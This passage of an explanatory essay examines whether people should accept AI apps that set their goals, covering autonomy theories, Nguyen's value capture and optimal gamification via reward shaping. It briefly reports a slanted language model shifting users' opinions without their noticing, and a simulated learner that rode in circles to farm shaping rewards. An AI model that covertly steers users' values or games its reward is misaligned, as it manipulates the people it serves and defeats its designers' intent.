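# Whether people should accept AI systems that set or structure their goals

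## How an AI system can set a person's goals, and what is at stake

People now let artificial intelligence help choose their goals. Chatbots draft study plans and career targets, fitness and language apps award points for meeting daily quotas, and recommender systems choose and order the products, people and ambitions each user sees. A goal here means any outcome a person is trying to bring about. The operator of a system is the company or body that runs it and decides what it should achieve. Whether people should accept such systems is a question for ethics and increasingly for policy. Much of the argument is about autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own aims and reasons.

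Official documents treat autonomy as important but differ on what protecting it involves. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, points out that the European Commission's expert group on AI puts respect for autonomy first among its four key principles and takes it to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while other guidelines call for humans to keep the power to decide. These demands are different, since a ban on deceptive targeting does not help the passenger of a driverless car who wants to take the wheel. Prunkl therefore splits autonomy into authenticity, meaning that a person's values and motives are really hers, and agency, meaning that she can act on them and has worthwhile options. Systems that set goals bear mainly on authenticity, because the user can still do what she wants and the worry is about how she came to want it.

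### The fitness app

Ruth, a hypothetical user, gets out of breath on the stairs and installs an AI fitness app to get fitter. The app can influence her goals in several ways. It can set her the goal of running five kilometres without stopping by the first of June. It can award points for each session and display her streak of unbroken days, so that protecting the streak becomes a goal. It can choose the videos in her feed, and after a month of watching marathon finishers she may want to run a marathon. Its chat coach can also talk her into a goal she had never mentioned, for example losing eight kilos.

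The written target and the coach's suggestion each give Ruth a goal in a sentence she can read, question and turn down. The feed arranges the surroundings in which she forms a goal, so she has no proposal to refuse. Points do a bit of both, because she can see the rule and ignore it, but the rule also changes what she gives up by taking a rest day. Someone could defend the written target by saying that she agreed to it, but that defence hardly makes sense for a wish that grew on her over a month of videos. Prunkl discusses this sort of influence as adaptive preference formation, in which a person comes to want whatever is on offer. The philosopher Jon Elster's illustration is the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides it never wanted them. Recommender systems that pre-select the options could produce the same adjustment in their users, though Prunkl cites only early studies for this.

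It also matters what kind of goal the app supplies. Ruth wants to be fit so that she can go hill-walking with her daughter, and she wants the walks for their own sake. The walks are a final goal; fitness and the five kilometres are instrumental goals, wanted for what they lead to. If the app sets her a bad instrumental goal, such as a distance that wrecks her knees, she can check it against the walks it is supposed to make possible. If it gives her a new final goal, she can only weigh it against the other things she cares about. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, place this weighing of new ends close to the centre of human autonomy and distinguish it from mere reasoning about means. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, make a similar distinction. They argue that a programmer who relies on an AI assistant and can no longer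 write code so well alone may have lost nothing important, because dependence in one task often gives people more control over higher-level goals. Losing control over one's values is much worse. In practice, an instrumental goal can turn into a final one, as it would if Ruth took up running to get fit for the hills but came to care mainly about keeping her streak.

### Three accounts of autonomy

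What would make any of these goals Ruth's own? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence (rational thought, self-control, freedom from serious self-deception) and authenticity. It also notes that a person can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs her own life but cannot stop smoking. Ruth is a competent adult, and the app raises doubt only about whether one particular aim is her own.

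Harry Frankfurt's account, probably the most influential, is about how a person's desires fit together. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a certain desire be the one that produces action. Suppose Ruth wants to go for a run one morning but also wants to stay in bed. If she wholeheartedly wants to act on the desire to run, then on this account the run is her own doing, whoever drew up the schedule. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, holds something close to this: a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and assimilates them to herself. If Ruth instead paces the kitchen at eleven at night to save her streak, wishing she did not care about it, she rejects the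 desire that moves her, so on Frankfurt's account she fails to govern herself.

However, the marathon wish passes as easily as the written target if Ruth stands behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), strict versions of the view hold that it makes no difference where a person's higher-order attitudes came from. Critics object that if a hypnotist implanted both a desire and a wholehearted endorsement of it, the subject would meet the conditions for autonomy but plainly seem to lack it. Ruth's situation is milder but similar. If the feed has changed both her wish to run and her idea of the person she ought to be, her approval comes from the same source as the wish she approves. A third-order desire could check the second-order one, but it would need checking too, and so on without end. Dworkin adds that the process of identification must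 itself meet certain procedural constraints. This seems right, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the constraints.

*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) bases a person's autonomy on how her desires developed. Under its conditions, as quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993), a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

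Suppose Ruth could read a log of how the app moved her from five kilometres to a half-marathon. If the log showed that the coach raised the distance because she was recovering well, she would probably not mind. If it showed that the coach raised it because users with a race scheduled cancel their subscriptions less often, she might well have resisted. On a historical view, the same goal can have a different standing in each case. Christman later recast the test in terms of alienation, asking whether she would judge the desire negatively or recoil from it after reflecting on how it arose. Prunkl concludes from that version that watching what users do cannot settle whether a system manipulates them, and that somebody has to find out whether they still endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect.

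The historical test also has gaps. Mele observed that its rationality condition covers only past reflection, so a desire with an acceptable history would pass even if its owner could no longer think sensibly about it. Christman told him in correspondence that he meant to require present rationality as well. Paul Benson's objection is harder to answer. In his example, a successful student spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the fashion industry's link between appearance and worth. She has absorbed it so deeply that she would not have resisted it even if she had watched it form. Ruth's eight-kilo goal could be a case of this, and no one could tell from a log of the coach's messages, because most of the influence would have come before she installed the app.

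Cases like the student's have led many feminist philosophers to relational accounts, on which autonomy depends on a person's social conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal versions from constitutive ones. On causal versions, other people help or hinder the development of the capacity for self-government. Jennifer Nedelsky writes that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships", such as those with parents, teachers and friends. A patient coach might strengthen Ruth's trust in her own judgment, while one that overrules her every morning might weaken it. On constitutive versions, the social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana requires that a person have real power and authority over the choices that direct her life. Two women might have identical thoughts about the same running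 target, but one can delete the app while the other would lose her health insurance by doing so. Frankfurt's account does not distinguish between them, but Oshana's gives a reason to, at least if losing the insurance would take away enough of the second woman's control over her life.

If the definition of autonomy includes social conditions, oppressed people may lack autonomy by definition. Autonomy usually protects people from interference for their own good, so those who already have the least power would then have the weakest protection. Serene Khader, in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), argues that socially constitutive accounts yield perverse conclusions when they are used to limit paternalism. For Ruth's case, the causal version seems safer because it directs attention to what the app does to her abilities and options without implying that somebody else should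 choose for her.

In this report, manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to something that others might otherwise have no right to do. Paternalism is interfering with or steering someone, without her consent, for her own good.

### Goals have always come partly from outside

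The first argument for accepting the app starts from the fact that Ruth did not invent the idea of getting fit. Her parents took her to swimming lessons, and a teacher put her in the cross-country team. Her employer sets her quarterly targets, and the designers of her childhood board games set the goals she pursued when she played them. Christman begins his theory by conceding that "no person is self-made". Even the language she uses to think about her aims is a social product, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy notes.

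An outside origin is not enough to make a goal someone else's, because if it were, hardly anybody would have goals of their own, and people do. So "the app gave it to you" is no objection by itself. Incompatibilists about autonomy could reject this, since they hold that we never govern a motive fully caused by events beyond our control. But their position applies to the cross-country teacher exactly as much as to the app, so it does not support a complaint about AI in particular. As Nedelsky argues, outside influence is also how people acquire the ability to set goals at all. An app that took Ruth through setting a target and reaching it could leave her better able to choose the next one alone.

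I think this argument succeeds, but only within limits, because brainwashing also comes from outside. It shows that an objector has to name some feature of the app other than its being an outside influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy frames the whole subject in a similar way. Its starting point is that everyone acts under influences they did not authorise, so a theory has to explain which of these undermine self-government and which are merely inputs to it.

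The comparisons are not equally good either. Parents may direct young children partly because young children cannot yet direct themselves, but Ruth is an adult. Employers and game designers are closer, since they set goals for adults, usually openly. An employee generally knows that a sales target serves the firm. Will Kymlicka offers a useful standard in reply to the charge that liberals imagine people stepping outside their whole upbringing at once. He argues that autonomy requires only that we can judge, and possibly reject, any particular task society gives us. Ruth can reject both the written target and the marathon wish today, but she has less reason to stop and examine the wish, because it came to her as her own.

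### What may be different about AI

Laitinen and Sahlgren note that AI systems can personalise each user's choice environment and keep changing it, whereas a poster in a gym is the same for everyone. A good personal trainer also adjusts to the client, and Ruth would pay extra for that. But Prunkl worries that analysing large amounts of data can also identify when a particular person decides badly. The knowledge that lets a coach pick the right distance for Ruth could also reveal that she agrees to almost anything on a Sunday night.

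That knowledge comes from constant measurement. A human coach might see Ruth once a week, but the app can log every run, every skipped run and every video she watches to the end, and use the record to change the next day's prompt. It can find out by trial and error what gets her to act, even if no one at the company understands why it works.

Scale also matters because a single system may carry the same leanings to millions of users. Parents push their children towards particular goals too, but different parents push in different directions, and a child who dislikes her family's ambitions will meet other ones at school. Buijsman and colleagues cite several studies in which ChatGPT's answers tended to match American norms and values, and they infer that users from elsewhere are most at risk of absorbing values that conflict with their own commitments. This inference is a prediction, since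 the studies examined the model's output and not its effect on users.

The evidence on opacity is better. Buijsman and colleagues report an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and co-workers in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had slanted for or against it. Both the posts and the opinions the writers reported afterwards leaned the model's way. Only 10% of participants noticed the slant when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it went against it. The experiment measured opinions shortly after a single task, so it is at most indirect evidence about lasting goals, but it bears directly on the historical account. An influence passes Christman's original, hypothetical test if the person would not have resisted it had she attended to it, even if she never noticed it. Buijsman and colleagues also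 require that she at least be able to become aware of a shift in her values, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. Parents and teachers would often fail a strict version of that requirement, as few of them could explain everything they passed on. With software, it is at least possible to keep a log and show it to her.

The operator also chooses the app's objective, which Ruth may never see. If the operator has tuned the app for subscription renewals, it will serve her well as long as getting fitter keeps her subscribed. Once she is fit enough for the hills and could happily stop, her interests conflict with the operator's. A trainer who charges by the session has the same conflict of interest, and people often hire trainers. But Ruth knows how the trainer earns his money, so she can discount his advice if he tells her that she now needs to run a marathon.

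## Games and scores: taking on a goal that someone else designed

Most adults have at some time played a game and enjoyed pursuing a goal that a stranger designed. A woman playing chess for the first time learns that she has to trap the enemy king, and she spends the next hour trying hard to do it, though she had no such goal before. The goal came entirely from someone else, just as a target set by Ruth's fitness app would, yet hardly anyone would say that it makes her less autonomous. The reasons for this also help to show what can go wrong when an app awards points.

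### What a game is

*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen 2019) starts from the short definition in Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The definition combines a goal, rules and an attitude to the rules. Suppose Ruth enters a five-kilometre race across town. Her goal is to get past a certain line, which anyone could describe without mentioning races. The rules forbid easier ways of getting there, such as taking a taxi or cutting through the shopping centre. She accepts the rules because without them she would have no race to run. A courier delivering a parcel to the house by the finish would take the taxi, because he only wants to get there. Suits calls the courier's kind of activity technical, meaning that it uses efficient means to reach an end that has value on its own.

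Players still try to be efficient within the rules, as Nguyen points out in the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a podcast interview about his book *The Score* (2026). Basketball players agree to dribble and not to use stepladders, and then they try to score as effectively as those limits allow.

Nguyen thinks Suits's definition describes one important kind of play, not all games as Suits thought, because some storytelling and make-believe games contain no obstacles. The kind it describes is the one that matters here, since points and streaks imitate it.

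### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

Nguyen developed his theory in the 2019 paper and in the book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He argues that a game designer creates the board or landscape and also decides what the player will try to do and which abilities the player will have. According to Kukla's summary of the book in *Sculpted Agency and the Messiness of the Landscape*, players take up a form of agency, including motivations, values and goals, and drop it when they leave the game.

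A small change in the scoring can alter what players care about. In the board game *Tigris & Euphrates*, players collect several categories of goods, but each player's score depends only on the category in which she holds the least. According to *Games Unlike Life* (Nguyen, 2023), players therefore spend the game worrying about their own weak spots and looking for their opponents'. If the designer had rewarded the largest total instead, players would have concentrated on collecting goods quickly.

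People take on a game's arbitrary goal for different reasons. Achievement players, as Nguyen calls them, want the win itself or the money and honour that come with it. Striving players take on an interest in winning so that they can have the struggle. He argues that striving play exists by describing his racquetball games with his spouse, which are evenly matched and exciting. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably refuse, since the lessons would spoil the games. Refusing would make no sense if his lasting aim were to win as often as possible. During a game, though, he has to try wholeheartedly to win or it is no fun. Nguyen's graduate adviser, Barbara Herman, described this as the difference between a goal and a purpose. When she invites friends over for cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun.

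Several features of striving play make it compatible with autonomy. The player chooses to start, usually knowing the rules. The goal applies only inside the game, which has a recognisable boundary and eventually ends. She can then drop the goal without losing anything she cares about. Nguyen's 2023 article adds that a player can always ask whether trying to win still serves her wider purposes, and stop if it does not, but she never has to justify the rest of her life by the game's goal. He describes fetching lumbar supports for a friend with a bad back while plotting to wreck her position on the board. He says it would be strange to tire her out before the game by making her explain Hegel's ontology, even though that would help him win.

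A goal like this counts as autonomous under both accounts that raised doubts about Ruth's marathon wish. The chess player meets Frankfurt's condition because she wants to be moved by the desire to win, at least until the game is over. She meets Christman's because she read the goal in the rules and so knows exactly where her desire came from.

### Whether the boundary holds

Elisabeth Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that people keep games so separate from the rest of life. Players still notice their friends' feelings during play and adjust their moves accordingly. Nguyen accepts this and suggests that an absorbed player "flickers", looking up now and then to see whether everyone is still enjoying themselves.

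Camp's worry that games affect players outside the game is more serious. Games train patterns of attention that can persist after play ends. A kind parent who plays Monopoly to pacify a child might become a little quicker to spot other people's financial weaknesses. Players may also get used to clear goals and start to expect them elsewhere. And because winning is so attractive, someone who began by striving for fun can come to simply want to win.

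Nguyen replies that a striving player's reasons for winning no longer apply once the game ends. This is a good answer to whether those reasons have any force outside the game. But Camp's point about habits is causal, and a habit can persist after a person has lost every reason for it. How often that happens is an empirical question that their exchange doesn't settle.

Elijah Millgram's *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency* (2023) describes a different problem, which he considers a limit on Nguyen's theory rather than an objection to it. Nguyen had described the world's games as a library of ways to act, but Millgram points out that nearly all of them have fixed goals and rules. Chess players, for example, don't propose halfway through a game that weakening the king should be enough to win. Outside games, people have to work out what their goals should be, and something they had never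 considered can overturn a sensible plan. This had happened to Millgram, who was writing in quarantine after a trip that had seemed well justified until the coronavirus epidemic disrupted it. Practice at reaching given goals may therefore do little to improve people's ability to choose goals.

Nguyen answers that players do choose which games to play. They try one, ask whether the hours were worth it, and move on to another, which gives them practice in making decisions about their goals. Millgram anticipated this reply and partly accepts it, but he notes that most people who use real libraries go straight to the book they came for instead of browsing. Nguyen concedes that a person forced to play a single game would get no such practice, and he thinks that turning work and education into games damages autonomy for that reason. So his defence covers people who play many games and think about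 them. Someone who has opened the same fitness app every morning for three years is much more like the player with only one game.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) uses that phrase for what happens when a simplified version of a person's values, usually a numerical one, takes over her reasoning. In his main example, a relative of his was looking forward to museums, operas and leisurely dinners on a long trip round Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet reached the day's step goal. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and exact, and they had no comparable number for an evening with a friend.

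He breaks the process into three steps. A person begins with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, such as Shelley's interest in being healthy. She then spends time in a setting that presents some value in an explicit form, typically simplified, standardised or turned into a number. Finally, that explicit version comes to dominate her reasoning in that area, though she hasn't adapted it to herself. On the holiday, it even determined how evenings that had little to do with fitness were spent.

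Many ordinary uses of numbers are not capture. If Ruth aims for a daily step total for three months and then asks whether she feels better and climbs the stairs more easily, she is using the total as a stand-in for what she wants, and she can change or abandon it. Someone who works for money to support her family is responding to an incentive, and she is captured only if money becomes what she cares about. Someone who is introduced to jazz by a friend and gradually finds her own reasons for liking it is not captured either.

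Nguyen also describes a less visible form, application capture. An academic still sincerely says that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges her own articles only by their citations and the rank of the journal. Application capture is a problem for Prunkl's proposal to ask users whether they still endorse their decisions on reflection. Ruth could honestly say that she values her health while basing every practical decision about it on her streak. An interviewer would have to ask about each decision to detect this.

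Nguyen considers value capture well documented and relies most on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, and so had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, in the online discussions that the sociologists studied, the rankings dominated most applicants' choices. This is good evidence that behaviour changed but weaker evidence that values did, because employers look at the rankings too, and an applicant who only wanted a job might have written much the same things. Espeland and Sauder did judge, however, that a majority cared about rank directly. Nguyen describes his own case in an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*. He took up philosophy because he loved its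 large questions, became obsessed with journal rankings in graduate school, and found himself writing philosophy that bored him.

### Why it might be harmful

John and Shelley bought their wristbands willingly, and many people buy such devices because a score will get them moving, so it is not obvious what has gone wrong. Nguyen says that a captured person outsources deliberation about her values, letting someone else decide what counts as doing well. He considers three ways this could be bad. It might be a loss of autonomy in itself, even if the person agreed to all of it at the start. A fully explicit value might be too crude to express what people care about. Or a standardised value might fit individuals badly.

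Nguyen's 2024 argument rests on the third. In the abstract of the preprint, he called continuing deliberation about one's values a central component of autonomy, but in a note to the published paper he says he is undecided about the autonomy argument. Reading the feminist literature on relational autonomy had led him to abandon an earlier version of it.

The argument about fit is based partly on Millgram's earlier work. People cannot deduce from a general idea of the good which particular goals will suit them. They have to adopt a goal, live with it for a while and notice whether they feel interest, which suggests that it suits them, or boredom or dread, which suggests that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he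 could, and began coming home restored. Value capture prevents this adjustment because the person keeps the goal exactly as she found it.

Nguyen thinks a better metric could not solve the problem, at least where large institutions supply the metrics, because they need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only locals could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but he can't tell from it whether a family could live on the land. Step counts and grades resemble acres. Ruth cannot change what a Fitbit counts as a step, just as she cannot rewrite a software licence before she clicks to accept it. She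 really does consent, but to the package as a whole, and her consent does not make the goal fit her.

### Why scores work in games and not in institutions

This explanation runs into a difficulty, which Nguyen calls the core puzzle of *The Score*. Scoring in a game is as thin and mechanical as any official metric, with perhaps one point for a cow and two for a piece of gold, yet people love it. In the Tanner Humanities Center interview, he says the difference is that people can stop playing a game. They can also switch to another game or change the rules at home, but a student cannot opt out of her grade average. He thinks the people who gamify work and education by adding points and levels copied the scoring but left out the freedom that made it harmless.

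That is persuasive for schools and offices, but John and Shelley could have taken off their Fitbits at any time, and that freedom was evidently not enough for them. One reason may be that, as Nguyen remarks, someone who adopts steps as her goal no longer has a standpoint from which to judge whether the steps are doing her any good. The lack of an ending probably matters too. When a card game finishes, the players decide whether to play again, but a daily step goal restarts at midnight, so the device never leaves the wearer without a target. Ruth's streak is worse in this respect because stopping destroys what she has built.

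### Replies in defence of scores

A score can express some simple goals well. In *The Value of Value Capture*, Ridge (2021) quotes a passage from Nguyen's 2020 book in which Nguyen himself allows that the language app Duolingo can strengthen autonomy, since learning a language is a clear goal and little is lost when an app turns it into points. He may concede too much, because learners have different aims. If one wants to talk to her grandmother in Portuguese and another wants to read Portuguese poetry, a count of completed lessons fits neither aim exactly. But both need vocabulary and grammar, so the count could serve them equally well for the first year.

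Ridge's own defence is bolder. He argues that an oversimplified value can be good for a person because it is inaccurate. He imagines someone at high risk of alcoholism whose life would go best if she drank occasionally. Any single drink carries a tiny risk, so she can reasonably decide to have one each time she considers it, but the risks add up. If each drink had one chance in a thousand of starting a disastrous relapse, a thousand drinks would carry a risk of about 63%. She would do better to believe, falsely, that a drink is never worth it. An app that counts her sober days to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone could help her keep that belief. Her value would be wrong in the sense that it is untrue, which Ridge distinguishes from being wrong in the sense that it makes her life go worse.

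This is an exception that Nguyen's paper allows for, since he says that capture involves a trade-off and is not always bad. It applies only when reconsidering the question is riskier for the user than never reconsidering it. That is true of many drinkers and smokers, but not obviously of someone deciding whether to go for a run. Ridge also mentions evidence that absolute rules can backfire when people who slip once assume that all is lost and start to binge.

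Another reply is that the person's own values may have been poor from the start. For his first two decades, Nguyen thought of exercise as running miles on a treadmill to burn calories. Someone whose only idea of fitness is being thin might well improve that idea by paying attention to how far she can walk. This reply seems right within limits, and a crude value that is not developing does not meet the first step of Nguyen's definition. A beginner can need a score as a place to start, just as a new climber needs the difficulty scale. The score stops being an improvement if she still uses it unchanged once she has enough experience to do better.

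John and Shelley's daily target ruined their holiday because it took priority over everything else until they had met it. The fault may also lie in maximising rather than in the score, in which case counting steps is fine as long as nobody tries to get as many as possible. But John and Shelley could in principle have met their target and gone to dinner, so capping the number would not have helped much. Being willing to miss the target on opera nights would have. Designers can also compute points so that they serve a person's own final goals, which raises separate questions about how to do the calculation.

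### A score made to measure

Nguyen says that captured people get their values "off the rack". An AI system could tailor Ruth's score more closely to her, so that no other user need have the same one. It might notice that she sleeps badly after evening runs, never skips a session in the woods and finds that her knees hurt on tarmac, and then award points for forty minutes on a forest path before lunch.

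Nguyen distinguishes two reasons why values can fit people badly. The first is that outsiders produce them. The second is scale, since everybody in a large group has to be able to understand and track a goal they share. To show that scale does harm by itself, he describes (with some details changed) a campaign in which he and his colleagues chose their own targets for the humanities at his university, which were 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to include creativity, but they had no way to track it over the years. By contrast, a personalised score removes much of the pressure of scale, because Ruth's points need not be comparable with anyone else's, but an outsider still produces them.

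Even when an AI system gives each user a different score, scale may still create some pressure to standardize. The company running the system has to decide whether millions of different scores are working, and the easiest way is to apply one measure to all of them, such as sessions completed or subscriptions renewed. Each user would then have a personalized goal, but the company would have designed all the goals to improve that same measure.

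If the operator is honest and the goal suits Ruth very well, though, Nguyen's published argument gives little ground for complaint. He assumes that people know their circumstances better than a distant institution can, and that they must adjust their values themselves to get ones that suit them. But a system that monitors Ruth's heart rate and asks how she felt after each run might have enough information to adjust them for her. If something still seems wrong, the reason is probably that taking part in forming one's values is good in itself, a claim about which Nguyen is undecided.

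Even a score that fits someone well could leave them less able to choose and change their own goals. Nguyen found out what he liked about climbing after trying distance running, trail running and deadlifting, and in doing so he learned to tell one kind of satisfaction from another. An app that had sent him straight to the elegant climbs might have given him the right goal without the ability to revise it when his body or his life changed. In Millgram's account, boredom signals that people should reconsider their goals. If the app detects that Ruth's interest is flagging and changes the points before she feels bored, she may never get that signal. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it suggests that Ruth could outsource more of her thinking to a well-fitted score than to a clumsy one, which would annoy her into thinking for herself.

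Much depends on who makes the changes. Ruth could let the app propose a scoring rule and then change it herself, as people change the rules of a board game at home. She might give double points for any walk with her daughter, refuse to count weight, and have the scheme expire on the first of June so that she has to decide whether she wants another. The app would still have supplied her first draft, as the friend did with jazz, but she would be adjusting it herself, which Nguyen thinks people stop doing when their values are captured.

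## Points computed to serve a person's own goals

If Ruth decides that a walk with her daughter should earn double points, she is guessing at the right number, as most app designers do. In *Gamification of Behavior Change*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspect that the developers of Habitica, an app that turns a to-do list into a role-playing game, chose its points largely by intuition. They cite a study in which only 49% of users found the app's rewards appropriate and most experienced counterproductive effects.

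The psychologist Falk Lieder and several co-workers developed a way to calculate the points instead. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, Lieder and Griffiths observe that people give too much weight to how a choice feels now and too little to what it leads to. Their method sets the points so that the option with the best long-term consequences also gives the most points immediately.

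### States, actions and values

The method describes a person's situation as a series of decisions. At any moment she is in some state, such as having a report half written. She picks an action, which brings her a reward and moves her to a new state. The reward is a number for how good or bad the action is in itself, so tiring work has a negative reward. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

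The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward she can expect from that state onwards if she always chooses the best action. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can also stand for the chance that she gets to continue, so a γ of 0.9 would suit a project with a one in ten chance of cancellation after each step. If an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, its long-term worth is r + γV(s′). V(s) is the largest such sum among the actions open to her.

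People notice r easily, but to work out V(s′) they have to think through everything that could follow, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each further step. Optimal gamification does that part for them. For moving from s to s′ it awards

points = γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the discounted value of the state she reaches minus the value of the state she leaves.

Suppose Ruth has a report to write this evening, and γ is 1, so later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Starting the report takes effort, which counts as −10, and finishing it earns 30. Watching a video earns 5 and ends her working day. The half-done report is worth 30, because she only has to finish it. The start of the evening is worth 20, because the report brings −10 + 30 = 20 and the video only 5. The end of the working day is worth 0, because there is nothing left to earn.

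| Step | Reward | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the report | −10 | 30 − 20 = +10 | 0 |
| Watch the video | +5 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −15 |
| Finish the report | +30 | 0 − 30 = −30 | 0 |

If Ruth looks only one step ahead, then without points she compares −10 for starting the report with +5 for watching the video, and she watches the video. With points, she compares 0 with −15 and starts the report. The best action always comes out at zero, and any other action at minus what she loses by choosing it. The video comes out at −15 because it gives her 5 when she could have had 20.

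The table also deducts 30 points for finishing a report, and few people would keep an app that did this. Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2021), in *Optimal to-do list gamification*, avoid the problem by treating completing the last task and collecting its reward as separate steps, so that the penalty is never applied to the work itself.

### Why nobody can farm the points

Suppose Ruth starts the report, collects her 10 points, deletes the draft and starts again. Deleting it takes her from a state worth 30 back to one worth 20, so she loses the 10 points. When γ = 1, the points on any route that returns to its starting state add up to zero. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the total is (V(B) − V(A)) + (V(C) − V(B)) + (V(A) − V(C)) = 0.

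A simpler scheme might give her 20 points for each task she begins. She would start the report tonight, because starting would now total +10 against the video's +5. But if she can drop the report without penalty and begin it again, every false start earns another +10. Five false starts would earn her 50 points without producing a report, while writing it once would earn her 40. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a real case from 1998. Two researchers were teaching a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for heading towards the goal, with no penalty for heading away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

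A badge that Ruth can earn only once would stop the repetition, but it could still lead her to make the wrong choice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 paper on rewards written by language models, makes this point about one-time milestone bonuses. If the report were worth only 8 to her, she should watch the video, but a one-time badge worth 20 would make the report look better.

The general result behind the method comes from machine learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved what is now usually called the shaping theorem. If Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step does not change which policies are best. The added amounts cancel along any route, not only a loop, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. (If γ is 1, the final state must have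 a potential of 0.) Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. They also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may lead to bad policies unless the designer knows something more about the problem.

The theorem holds for any potential, but only a good one helps a short-sighted person. Suppose an app badly underestimates Ruth's states, assigning 12 to the half-done report and 10 to the start. Starting now then totals −8 and watching the video −5, so if Ruth looks only one step ahead, she watches the video. If she looked two steps ahead, she would still choose correctly, because the report would bring 10 altogether. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a more dramatic example, in which a program has to cross a grid without falling into lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a program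 halfway to the goal earns at most 0.12 for a step forward and 0.5 for stepping into the lava, although the best policy is still to reach the goal.

The classical theorem also assumes a fixed potential, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasises. An app that keeps revising its model of Ruth would need one of the theorem's later extensions, which allow the potential to change over time.

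### The flight game

Lieder and Griffiths first tested the method with a game in which players flew an aeroplane between six cities. Each flight earned or lost points, and after each one the round had a one in six chance of ending. The only way to gain points overall was to keep repeating a route of four flights worth +140, −30, −70 and −30, which added 10 points per lap. Most players without help refused the flight that lost 70 points.

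For three groups, the researchers altered the numbers on the map without telling the players. One group saw payments that included the optimal points. The researchers also added the same number to every flight to keep the average payment unchanged, which favoured no route because players could not make a round last longer. The best flight from each city then showed +2, and the alternatives showed between 0 and −76. Another group got points based on a rough estimate of value, the distance to Smithsville, where the +140 flight began. The last group got points based on a rule of thumb, which added 50 to any flight that brought them closer to Smithsville and deducted nothing for flying away from it.

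Scored on the original payments, the median player lost 18.75 points per round without help, lost 5.00 with the rough estimate, and gained 5.00 with optimal points. With the rule of thumb, the median player lost 21.25, which was not significantly different from the result without help.

The failure came from the numbers on the map. A shorter loop of three flights earned −70, −70 and +140, for a total of zero. With the bonuses built in, it appeared to earn 37 per lap, while the profitable loop of four flights appeared to earn 26, so even a perfect planner who trusted the map would have chosen wrongly. Players in this group also got worse with practice, choosing the correct flight out of Jonesville less often in the last five rounds than in the first five.

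These players saw only altered payments, not separate points, and an app usually cannot alter the rewards people get in real life. A second experiment, with payments in dollars, therefore left the payments unchanged and showed the optimal points as stars. The stars had no cash value but raised the player's level in the game. When the stars appeared beside the payments and players had to add the two, the median result was a loss of $0.50 per round, not significantly better than the $0.73 loss without stars. When the number of stars already included the payment, the median player gained $0.17.

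So people benefited when the software did the addition for them. The instructions had told these players that they could earn the most by always taking the flight with more stars, which makes the stars hard to distinguish from advice. Lieder's group thinks that telling people what to do would probably undermine their motivation, whereas points leave them free to choose. That may be right, but none of the group's first four experiments included people who received only a recommendation, so the results do not show that points work better than recommendations.

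### To-do lists

The next two experiments used ordinary, dull work. In one, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments and earned a $20 bonus only if they finished them all. Some saw a plain list, and others saw the same number of points beside every task. For the rest, the app calculated how much closer each task would bring them to the bonus and showed the result as either points or virtual dollars, so harder tasks were worth more.

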